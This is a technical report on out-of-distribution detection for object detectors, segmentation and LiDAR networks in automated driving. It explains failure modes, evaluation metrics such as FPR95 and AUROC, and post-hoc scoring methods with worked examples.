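# Out-of-distribution detection for multi-object scene perception in automated driving

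## What a perception network sees and how it fails on unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a neural network receives input unlike its training data. In automated driving, the network is usually a perception network, which turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the road users and obstacles around the vehicle. Other software plans a path from that description. Researchers call input in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OoD) if it does not. A monitor is a component that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when a frame, or something in it, looks OoD.

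Developers build a perception network from a large set of recorded scenes. They label the objects in these scenes from a fixed list of classes and hold back some scenes for testing, so the training and test scenes share a distribution. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) warned in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that a test score is therefore a poor guide to performance after deployment, when conditions and objects appear that were not in the recordings. Most networks are also built on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes.

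### From one image to a list of objects

Suppose a camera on a moving vehicle records a street with four parked cars, a pedestrian at the kerb and a mattress in the lane ahead. An object detector is a network that returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The detector in this example has the seven street-scene classes from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026): car, pedestrian, truck, motorcycle, bus, bicycle and trailer. The mattress belongs to none of these classes, so it is an unknown object.

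Processing starts with feature extraction, in which a stack of layers reduces the image to a coarse grid. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that summarise the patch of image around it. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced an older but still widely used design that turns an image of 1000 by 600 pixels into a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. It places nine reference boxes of different sizes and proportions on every cell, roughly 20,000 in all. For each box, the network computes a correction to its position and size, and an objectness score. This score rates whether the box contains something from a set of object classes rather than background, so the trained classes already shape this early filter. The network then drops boxes that heavily overlap a higher-scoring one, which leaves about 2,000. In many of the paper's tests, at most 300 of these went on to a second stage,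 which assigned classes and refined the coordinates.

Later designs, including the fast YOLO family, arrange the layers differently. According to *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), detectors still share the logic of discarding regions with low objectness as background and giving the rest a class and a location. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors usually deliver about a thousand predictions per image at this point.

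A confidence threshold removes most of the candidate boxes. Montoya and colleagues set it at the value that gives the best detection accuracy on ID test data; the YOLO default is 0.25. Many detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident box among those that cover much the same area. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If three candidates cover one parked car with confidences of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.22, a threshold of 0.25 removes the last and suppression removes the middle one, leaving one box. If the network detects the trained classes correctly, the final list for this street contains four cars and a pedestrian.

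A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so the mattress's pixels always get a label, perhaps "road" or "car", and a score that a monitor can examine. Ilyas and colleagues identify this as the main difference from detectors, whose sparse output can omit an object entirely. A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. A network can label each point or draw three-dimensional boxes around groups of points. If it draws boxes, it can miss objects just as an image detector does, but the raw points on the mattress remain in the data even if no box encloses them.

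### Ignored objects and confused objects

The detector can fail on the mattress in two ways. In the first, it places candidate boxes on the mattress, but the highest-scoring one is labelled "car" with a confidence of 0.14, so the threshold removes it. The detector then outputs four cars and a pedestrian, the same list it would output if the lane were empty. An unknown object that has no box in the final list is called an ignored object.

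When the vehicle is a few metres closer, the best candidate reaches 0.62 for "car" and passes both filters, so the list now holds five cars. The mattress is now a confused object, an unknown object that the detector reports as one of its trained classes. A planner that receives this list at least treats the space as occupied, though it may predict that the fifth car will drive off. In tests, Montoya and colleagues call an object ignored if no predicted box reaches an intersection over union of 0.5 with the human-annotated box, and confused if a box reaches 0.5 but carries a trained class.

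Street recordings contain many objects outside a detector's class list. Because nobody labelled them, training explicitly teaches the detector to treat them as background, as Joseph (2021) noted in *Towards Open World Object Detection*. But Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues (2020) found in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that detectors report some unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence.

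The design of many classifiers helps explain their high confidence on unfamiliar input. They end in a softmax, a function that converts raw outputs into shares adding up to one across the trained classes, with no share for "none of these" unless the developers add one. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures were classified as some digit with a probability of 0.95 or more. A detector also has a background option, which helps, but Dhamija's result shows that it does not help enough.

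How often each failure occurs depends heavily on the images. Ilyas and colleagues ran a detector trained only on known classes over three sets of images with unusual objects on or near roads. They counted any box on an unknown object as a hit, whatever class the detector assigned. The detector boxed 142 of 557 unknown objects (25.5%) in RoadObstacle, 553 of 1,928 (28.7%) in LostAndFound and 445 of 731 (60.9%) in RoadAnomaly, which consists of photographs from the web. The RoadAnomaly figure overstates the detector's ability, because the detector also produced 6,772 boxes there that matched no unknown object, and with that many boxes some will land on unknown objects by chance.

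Wu and colleagues measured the opposite tendency, in which a detector reports objects of trained classes that are not there. They collected 1,000 images of things that resemble trained classes and 1,000 of very different things or plain backgrounds, and screened both sets to remove trained classes. A YOLO detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K reported 701 objects in the first set and 666 in the second, nearly all false. The images come from a general photo collection rather than from roads, so the counts show that the failure occurs but not how often it occurs in traffic.

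How closely an unknown object resembles the trained classes affects which failure is more common. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate unknown objects more often when they look like a trained class, but also mistake them for a known class more often. Detectors mostly ignore objects that look very different. On one existing test set, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K produced no box on 59% of the images. Very different objects may therefore be harder for a detector than similar ones, since it tends to produce no box for a monitor to score. For image classifiers, similar objects are generally considered harder.

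### Untrained classes, changed appearance and ordinary errors

A mattress is OoD because its class is missing from the network's list. Parked cars in fog are OoD because they no longer look like the cars in the training images, though "car" is still the right answer. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Their example of an untrained class is a dog that crosses the road in front of a network with no dog class. They list weather, lighting and camera defects, such as shifted pixels and random noise, under changed appearance. Both can occur together, as with a mattress in fog.

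The survey uses "semantic shift" for an intermediate group of inputs, in which the image is clean and the object belongs to a trained class but has unfamiliar attributes. Examples are an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training images date from summer. Most of the OoD literature instead uses "semantic shift" for untrained classes.

Noise filtering or a backup sensor can help with a degraded image, because a correct answer exists and the network might still find it. No class on the network's list is correct for the mattress, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the recovery action must not rely on a better estimate of the class.

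A detector can also fail on input that is not OoD, for example by missing a parked car of a common model and colour on a clear day. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes such errors to overfitting, training data with too little variety, and networks with too little capacity. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar input can't be expected to catch them.

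Ferreira and colleagues go further and argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. They would set aside the notion of OoD as ambiguous, because some OoD input is safe and some ID input is dangerous. They have a point, since an alarm in light fog makes the ride less comfortable and no safer if the detector still finds every car. But the cause of a wrong prediction still matters, because more data of the usual kind will not fix errors on untrained classes. Even Ferreira and colleagues want developers to test against each type of threat separately.

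### Why the monitor cannot check the answer

Cheng and colleagues list the possible errors in a detector's output: a missing object, a ghost object where there is nothing, a wrong class, or a box of the wrong size. Testers can find all of these by comparing the output with the ground truth, the true list of objects, which annotators create by drawing boxes on the recorded images by hand. No ground truth is available on the road. In other kinds of software monitoring, a program can often read the system's state directly and check it against a rule, but a perception monitor cannot directly read whether a mattress lies in the lane, because that is what the perception system has to determine.

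That leaves indirect evidence, for which Cheng and colleagues name four sources:

- Sensor redundancy. If the LiDAR returns points from a raised surface in the lane and the camera's list has nothing there, one of the two is wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that checked a camera network's outline of the road against road boundaries computed from laser points.
- Domain knowledge. A "car" that is twenty centimetres high, or that jumps sideways by three metres between frames, conflicts with what engineers know about cars and motion.
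- Consistency over time. An object that appears in one frame, disappears in the next and then returns was probably there throughout. One method in Rahman's survey combined this with a comparison of the left and right images of a stereo camera in order to find missed objects.
- The network's internal state. Each neuron takes a value, its activation, for a given input. The activations behind the false "car" on the mattress may differ from those that real cars produced in training.

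Consistency checks look for outputs that conflict with one another, so they miss a mattress that the detector fails to detect in every frame and both cameras, or that it steadily classifies as a car. A second sensor works better when the detector misses the mattress entirely, provided the sensor registers such a low object at a useful distance. Most OoD monitors rely on the network's internal state or its output confidences. Schotschneider and colleagues judge that internal-state methods often need a lot of computation, that confidence checks work less well when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong output, and that no single monitor covers every risk. A monitor must also raise the alarm while the vehicle still has room to brake, whichever evidence it uses.

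### Scores, thresholds and two common metrics

An OoD monitor gives each frame, box, pixel or laser point it examines a single score. In this report, a high score means the item is familiar. Wu and colleagues use the opposite scale, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing papers. Items that score at or above a threshold are accepted as ID. Items below it raise an alarm, which is a false alarm if the item is actually ID.

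In this example, a detector outputs 20 boxes on ID objects and 5 boxes on unknown objects, which it reports as cars. Eighteen of the ID boxes score above 0.80. The other two, on a half-hidden car and a distant pedestrian, score 0.60 and 0.30. Among the boxes on unknown objects, the one on the mattress scores 0.70, and the others score 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | False alarms among 20 ID boxes | Unknown objects accepted, of 5 |
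|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

FPR95, where FPR stands for "false positive rate", is the share of OoD items that the monitor accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID items. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 ID items, so the threshold is 0.60. The mattress is the only one of the five OoD items that passes, so FPR95 is 20%. The convention treats ID as the positive class, which makes the accepted mattress a false positive. An engineer who thinks of an alarm as a positive will misread FPR95 as the share of ID items that the monitor rejects.

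AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of accepted ID items against the share of accepted OoD items as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID item scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OoD item, with ties counted as half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The ID item scores higher in all 90 pairs involving the eighteen high-scoring boxes, in 4 of 5 involving the half-hidden car, and in 2 of 5 involving the distant pedestrian. The total is 96 of 100, so AUROC is 96%. A monitor that guessed at random would get 50%.

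AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same monitor. Montoya and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K on images of unrelated objects, using its own highest class probability as the score. AUROC was 80%, which seems adequate, but FPR95 was 78%, meaning that the threshold that kept 95% of the ID detections also let through 78% of the false ones. Both metrics cover only scored detections, so a mattress that the detector missed affects neither.

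## Choosing what to flag: a frame, a box, a pixel or a point

A monitor can flag only what it scores, so its designer must first choose whether to score the whole camera frame, each box the detector outputs, each pixel, or each LiDAR point. Monitors for image classifiers rarely require this choice, because a classifier usually gives each image one label. Most early work on OoD detection assumed image classification, and several of its assumptions do not hold for street scenes.

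### One image, one label, one decision

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the classification problem in a form that later surveys have adopted. An image X and its label Y come from a joint distribution P(X, Y). Covariate shift, their term for changed appearance, alters the distribution of images P(X) but not of labels P(Y). Semantic shift, their term for untrained classes, alters both. They define OoD detection as finding test images with semantic shift without making the classifier less accurate on ID images. Under this definition, an OoD image cannot share a label with the training data.

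Researchers test image-level monitors on images that are either entirely ID or entirely OoD, and the monitor makes one decision per image. For example, they might train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then mix CIFAR-10 test images with pictures of house numbers from SVHN.

Yang and colleagues also compare OoD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection. They distinguish the five tasks by the kind of shift to be detected, the number of ID classes, whether the system must also classify ID input, and whether all the data are available from the start. A successor survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps this scheme. None of the four criteria concerns where in an image the unfamiliar thing is. Yang and colleagues mention object detection,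 segmentation and LiDAR only briefly, among the directions for future work.

They expect most classifiers to keep working under covariate shift such as fog, so an alarm in fog would usually count as a mistake. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should reject any input that deviates from its training data. Driving falls somewhere between these cases, because the detector's output may stay correct in light fog but not in thick fog.

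### What changes when a frame holds many objects

By this definition, the street with four parked cars, a pedestrian and a mattress is not OoD, because it shares the labels "car" and "pedestrian" with the training data, even though the mattress is OoD. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* to the benchmarks of the time, most of which treated entire images as anomalous. They also measured the anomalous regions in the Lost and Found dataset, which fill 0.11% of the image on average. In an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, that is 660 pixels, or a square about 26 pixels on a side.

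Most of the remaining image is road, sky and buildings, which have no class on the detector's list. Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, note that this prevents a direct transfer of scores from classification, where every image has a class, or from segmentation, where every pixel has one. Detectors also differ in how they deal with background, as Dhamija and colleagues show:

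- Faster R-CNN has an extra background class, and its probabilities add up to one. But the background probability can exceed that of the correct class even on a known object, so in evaluation the software reads each class probability separately.
- RetinaNet gives each class an independent probability, and these need not add up to one.
- YOLO detectors compute an objectness score before the class scores.

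The "highest class probability" is therefore a different quantity in each design.

The background also includes unknown objects that appear in the training images without a box. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, call these unlabelled unknowns and distinguish them from unseen unknowns, which do not appear in those images at all. A street bench might be unlabelled, and their example of an unseen object is an electric scooter. Neither is in the detector's class list, but training has taught the detector to suppress only the bench. Ammar and colleagues therefore do not regard unlabelled objects as fully OoD, and they found that earlier studies had mixed the two cases.

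The choice also changes how many decisions the monitor makes per frame. On this street, a monitor that scores boxes makes six decisions if the detector reports the mattress as a car. If the detector ignores the mattress, the monitor makes five and the mattress gets no score. A monitor that scores pixels makes 600,000 decisions, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pixels would on average flag 30,000 pixels in an ordinary frame.

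Hashemi and colleagues ran into two further problems when they tried to adapt a monitor built for classifiers. The original monitor recorded the typical range of activations for each class and checked whether a new image of that class stayed within it. A street image with a car and a pedestrian would contribute to the ranges of both classes. But the pedestrian may cover a small part of the image and influence only a few neurons, and which neurons these are changes with the pedestrian's position. The "pedestrian" range would then consist mostly of activations caused by road and buildings. Each new frame would also need a separate check for every class in it. They solved both problems by dropping the class information and checking the whole frame once, so an alarm no longer shows which object caused it.

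### Multi-label classification as a halfway case

A multi-label classifier can assign several labels to an image but does not locate the objects. For the example street, it would output "car" and "pedestrian". Each class has its own yes-or-no output, computed from a raw number called a logit, so the class probabilities do not have to sum to one.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC with 20 classes and MS-COCO with 80, and tested them on images from 20 other classes. The highest logit worked well as a score, with an AUROC of 90.9% for VOC and 90.3% for COCO. The average logit was close to chance, at 47.9% and 55.5%. Applying a softmax to the outputs lowered AUROC on COCO by 19.6%. If a car and a pedestrian are both clearly present, a softmax splits the total probability between them, so each gets a lower score.

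The highest logit uses evidence from only one label. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed a score called JointEnergy that uses all of them. For K classes with logits f₁ to f_K, it is

JointEnergy = log(1 + e^f₁) + … + log(1 + e^f_K).

A strongly negative logit adds almost nothing to this sum, and a large positive one adds roughly its own value. Suppose an image of a single car gives a logit of 4 for "car" and −6 for each of the six other street classes, and an image of only a mattress gives −3 for each of the seven. Adding the raw logits gives −32 for the car and −21 for the mattress, so the mattress would rank as more familiar. JointEnergy gives 4.03 and 0.34, so the car correctly ranks as more familiar. On COCO, with unfamiliar images from the ImageNet collection, Wang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of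 33.5% for JointEnergy, 43.5% for the highest logit and 95.5% for the sum of raw logits.

If the full street has logits of 4 for "car", 3 for "pedestrian" and −6 for the rest, and the mattress doesn't change them, JointEnergy is 7.08. The street with the mattress therefore scores as more familiar than the image of a single car. This is intended, because Wang and colleagues count an image as OoD only if it contains no trained class.

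*YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition but borrows more from object detection. It removes the box coordinates from a YOLO detector and keeps the objectness and class scores in each grid cell. For each class, it takes the highest product of the two scores on each of three grids and adds the results. The image's score is the largest of these totals. The network learns low objectness from the unlabelled parts of its training images, so it needs no separate collection of OoD pictures. In one test it lowered FPR95 by 12.27% compared with other methods.

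YolOOD relies on unfamiliar things having low objectness, but low objectness also makes a detector ignore the mattress. The signal is also unreliable, since Dhamija and colleagues found that YOLO detectors give high objectness to many unknown objects. Multi-label methods solve part of the problem by combining evidence from several classes, but they can't flag one unknown object among known ones, which is the usual case in traffic.

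### What each unit can report

The table applies the four units to the mattress scene, with a camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels.

| Unit | What an alarm can report | What it cannot report | Cost per frame | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | The scene as a whole is unusual | Where the mattress is, or that a mattress caused the alarm | One score | None beyond a set of frames accepted as ID, for a monitor that ignores classes |
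| Box | The fifth "car" does not resemble a car | The mattress, if the detector ignores it | Six scores if the mattress has a box | The boxes and classes that the detector already uses |
| Pixel | An unfamiliar region lies in the lane, with or without a box | Its distance, or whether it is one object or two | A segmentation network and 600,000 scores | A class for every pixel |
| Point | Unfamiliar points lie at a measured distance and height | The mattress, if too few laser pulses return from it | A LiDAR sensor, a 3D network and one score per point | A class for every point |

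Frame scores suit changes that affect the whole image. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, describe this using the probability density of the training data. If a mattress lies on a clear road, the density is near zero for the patch that shows the mattress and for its label, but the whole frame is still plausible. In fog, the density of the whole frame is near zero, although every label in it is familiar. They therefore pair a frame score for fog with pixel scores for unknown objects. They found no benchmark of frame scores for segmentation networks, so they made a foggy version of Lost and Found.

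The pairing is a simplification, as they acknowledge. A leaf on the windscreen and an overturned truck are both local changes in appearance, so a frame score may miss them just as it may miss the mattress.

Scoring each box is the least demanding way to flag individual objects with a frozen detector. However, it cannot flag objects the detector misses, and in two of the tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the detector missed roughly three quarters of the unknown objects.

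Pixel scores avoid this dependence, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews the work on using them for road obstacles. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a network that classifies each pixel separately is uncertain along the boundaries of objects, which causes numerous false alarms. For example, the outline of every parked car can be flagged as unfamiliar. One remedy is to classify masks, which are groups of pixels that belong together, instead of single pixels. A planner needs some such grouping anyway, because it has to steer around whole objects.

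LiDAR points add distance, and LiDAR works in the dark, but researchers have studied OoD detection much less on point clouds than on images. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that early work either scored the boxes of an already trained 3D detector or left out localisation. Li and colleagues describe one evaluation that used human-annotated boxes instead of the detector's. This assumes that the vehicle has already found every object, so the test cannot count objects the detector missed. Several studies also had no real unknown objects to test on, so they inserted simulated ones into recorded scans or resized familiar objects until they looked odd.

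A benchmark called STU has since given researchers a common test for detecting unfamiliar points, and results have improved quickly. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 61.31% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best. Average precision is the share of flagged points that are truly OoD, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more of them. The paper attributes the weakness of earlier OoD scores partly to class imbalance. Some classes account for far more laser points than others, but those scores were computed as if all classes were equally common.

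### Rejecting wrong detections or finding unknown objects

Even when researchers agree on what unit to flag, they disagree about what a monitor should achieve. One approach, usually called OoD object detection, tries to reject wrong detections by deciding which of the detector's boxes to distrust. The other, open-set object detection, requires the system to place a box on the unknown object and label it "unknown". Montoya and colleagues report that the two communities have diverged and use separate methods, metrics and benchmarks.

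The standard benchmark for rejecting detections uses images that should contain no trained class, so every box the detector predicts counts as wrong, wherever it lies. Montoya and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of camels in which the detector reports a car that is not there. A monitor that flags the false car gets full credit even though the system has not found the camels. Flagging the car is still useful, since a planner should not act on a car that does not exist, but it is not the same as finding unknown objects.

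Dhamija and colleagues gave the first formal statement of open-set detection in 2020, which required a detector only to find known objects and reject unknown ones. Later studies added the goal of localising unknown objects, which Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue is ill-posed in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*. A detector must learn what to box, but nobody can specify this in advance if an unknown object can be anything. A car's tyres, mirrors and headlights are objects too, and photographs contain many things that no annotator has boxed. This difficulty does not arise in classification, where someone has already chosen the image to be judged.

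Hosoya and colleagues propose restricting the unknowns to new members of a known group, such as traffic signs from a region that the training data did not cover. This fixes the targets, so testers can count both missed objects and false boxes. In this setting, three published open-set methods performed about the same as or worse than a simple baseline that thresholds an ordinary detector's uncertainty. The restriction makes the evaluation valid, but it excludes the mattress, which is neither a vehicle nor a traffic sign.

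Ammar and colleagues extend the idea to several groups at once. Their dataset, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 road images, with 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones from the same groups. To keep out indoor scenes, they removed every image that contained household items, including furniture. This rule would also exclude a street photograph with a mattress labelled as furniture, so the dataset leaves out a common kind of lost cargo.

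In driving, location can also narrow the target. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition that requires a relevant object "in a relevant location". By that definition, a tyre needs its own box if it is in the lane but not if it is on a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues call the definition ambiguous because it depends on both the objects and where they are. That is a fair objection to a general theory of unfamiliar data, but the dependence on location is an advantage for a vehicle, because its planner already has to work out which strip of road the vehicle will use.

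### How driving surveys divide the field

Surveys of anomaly detection for driving sort methods by properties that general surveys leave out. In *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) group methods first by sensor: camera, LiDAR, radar, combinations of these, and lists of detected objects. Within each group, they record the detection approach, the type of unusual situation, the test data and whether the method is fast enough to run in a vehicle.

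For the type of situation they use levels of "corner cases", a term for rare or unexpected situations. Breitenstein and colleagues order these levels by how hard they expect detection to be:

- Pixel level: dead pixels, dirt on the windscreen or glare from a low sun. The name refers to faults in the image and has nothing to do with scoring each pixel.
- Domain level: a lasting change of conditions, such as snow or a country that drives on the left.
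- Object level: something new, such as a bear on a residential street.
- Scene level: known objects in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration.
- Scenario level: a pattern that unfolds over several frames, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer.

The general taxonomy by Yang and colleagues explicitly excludes anomalies of context and number, which occur at the scene level. At a demonstration, for example, every box may hold an ordinary pedestrian, so a monitor that scores boxes one by one may not flag anything. One method in Bogdoll's survey handles this case by counting the detected objects of each class and comparing the counts with those in normal traffic. Detecting scenario-level anomalies requires a sequence of frames, a larger unit than any in the table above. Of the 25 camera methods that Bogdoll and colleagues tabulate, 13 address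 the object level, nine the scene level and three the domain level.

The levels also depend on the sensor. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces a grid by Heidecker and colleagues that sets the levels against camera, LiDAR and radar. For example, overexposure affects cameras and interference affects radar. One study in Bogdoll's survey found that rain makes LiDAR scans sparser and noisier. A monitor tuned on scans from dry weather may therefore flag points on familiar cars.

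Schmidt and colleagues object that these lists are based on situations people find difficult rather than on what a network has learned. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that some automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. The criticism is right for OoD detection in the strict sense, because adding snow scenes to the training data can make snow ID. The levels are still useful as a checklist of situations to record and test, if the tester checks each one against the training data.

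The choice of unit also depends on whether a monitor runs online, in the moving vehicle, or offline, on stored recordings. Bogdoll and colleagues generally count a method as online if it or a similar one exceeds ten frames per second. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames. Speed alone is not enough. One domain-level method in the survey runs in real time but needs a batch of images to report a shift, so it could reveal a gradual change in conditions but not a mattress in the next frame. For offline use, Breitenstein and colleagues propose using corner-case detectors to select recordings for training and testing. A frame score is often sufficient for this, because a person who opens the flagged image can find the mattress.

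## Scoring each detected box without retraining the detector

A developer can add a monitor that scores a trained detector's boxes without changing the detector's weights. This "frozen" detector finds exactly the same objects as before, and the developer has no new images to label. Most available scoring methods come from image classification, where they are called post-hoc because developers add them after training.

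These scores transfer fairly easily because a detector classifies each box much as a classifier labels an image. Montoya and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the monitor retrieves the raw class outputs for each box that remains after confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression.

### Scores from the class outputs

The detector's last layer produces one logit per class, and in Faster R-CNN one more for the background. Suppose the box on the mattress has these logits:

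| Car | Truck | Trailer | Bus | Pedestrian | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For K trained classes with logits f₁ to f_K and a background logit f_b, it is the largest value among the trained classes of

e^f_k / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K + e^f_b).

e³ is 20.09 and the eight exponentials add up to 32.46, so the MSP is 0.62. The detector already outputs this value as its confidence, so the score requires no extra computation.

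Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits without turning them into shares. In its basic form, the energy of an input is −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K). Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the monitor reverses the sign to get a score that is high for familiar input:

energy score = log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K).

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the energy score for a single box by summing over the trained classes. For the mattress, the exponentials for the seven trained classes, excluding the background, add up to 29.74, which gives an energy score of 3.39.

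Now suppose a half-hidden parked car has the same logits as the mattress, but each is 4 higher. Its MSP is still 0.62, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy score is 7.39, so the energy score separates the car from the mattress and the MSP does not. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Using the energy score instead of the MSP lowered that classifier's average FPR95 over six sets of OoD images from 51.0% to 33.0%.

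They also showed that, in a classifier without a background output, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both the largest logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID input, so the subtraction removes some of the evidence that distinguishes ID from OOD input.

The energy score also has a weakness, because it can never be lower than the largest logit. A logit of 9 for "car" would make the mattress score as more familiar than the half-hidden car, whatever the mattress's other logits were.

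Some scores developed for classifiers carry over only partly to detectors. ODIN, for example, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly changes the input image in a direction computed from the network's gradients. Du and colleagues set the constant to 1,000 but left the image unchanged, arguing that the cropping step inside a region-based detector prevents gradients from passing all the way through.

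### Scores from distances between features

A monitor can also score a box using its feature, the list of activations that a chosen layer produces for that box. If the features of training cars lie close together, the feature of a mattress that the detector labels "car" may lie far from them, even though the mattress's logits look ordinary.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class. From the training data, the developer computes the mean feature μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. For a box with feature z, the score is

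−min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where training features vary little. Suppose a feature consists of two independent numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25. A box that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first number scores −4/4 = −1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second scores −4/0.25 = −16, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

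The formula assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed and that all classes share the same covariance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that many image classifiers violate both assumptions, and that variation in the length of the feature vectors is a large part of the problem. Of two classifiers they compared with similar accuracy, one had an FPR95 of 31.3% and the other 58.2%. In the second, feature lengths varied far more than the assumed distribution allows, and inputs with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether they were ID or not. Plain black images often pass such a monitor because they produce small activations. Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, which improved results consistently across 44 classifiers.

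The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The monitor stores the features of many training boxes and scores a new box by

−‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored feature. This method also uses features scaled to unit length. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the choice between the two distances as a trade-off. The Mahalanobis score is compact but rigid, while nearest neighbours follow the data closely but need a stored reference set that someone must search and maintain. With features of 2,048 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries however much training data there is. A reference set of 100,000 boxes would hold about 205 million numbers.

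### Which features belong to a box

An image classifier has one feature per image, but a detector computes most of its activations for the whole frame. Only some detector designs let the monitor tie a feature to one box.

Faster R-CNN makes it easy to score each detected box without retraining. For each candidate box, it crops the matching region from the feature map, resamples it to a small fixed grid and passes it through a box head, which consists of two fully connected layers followed by the class outputs. The box head therefore computes separate activations for each box.

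On YOLOv8, Montoya and colleagues could test only scores based on class outputs, because they found no late features that they could link to a single predicted object.

Transformer detectors refine a set of vectors, called queries, by comparing them with the image. *Proto-OOD* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) explains that in RT-DETR, a fast detector of this type, one query vector determines both the class and the box. The query is therefore the natural feature for that box.

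The monitor can also crop a feature map from an earlier stage of the detector to each predicted box, so it does not depend on the detector's final layers. SAFE and PLUM, described below, both do this. The approach needs only a feature map and a box, so it should also suit YOLO detectors, but the published results for the two methods cover Faster R-CNN and a transformer detector.

### The standard benchmark

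Most work on scoring boxes uses the benchmark that Du and colleagues released with VOS, their method for retraining a detector. It has two ID datasets. PASCAL-VOC has classes such as person, car, horse and sofa. The driving dataset BDD100K has ten classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. The OoD images come from the photo collections MS-COCO and OpenImages. Du and colleagues checked them by hand and removed any that showed a class the detector was trained on.

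| ID dataset | Classes | Training images | ID test images | OoD images from MS-COCO | OoD images from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 20 | 16,551 | 4,952 | 930 | 1,761 |
| BDD100K | 10 | 69,853 | 10,000 | 1,880 | 1,761 |

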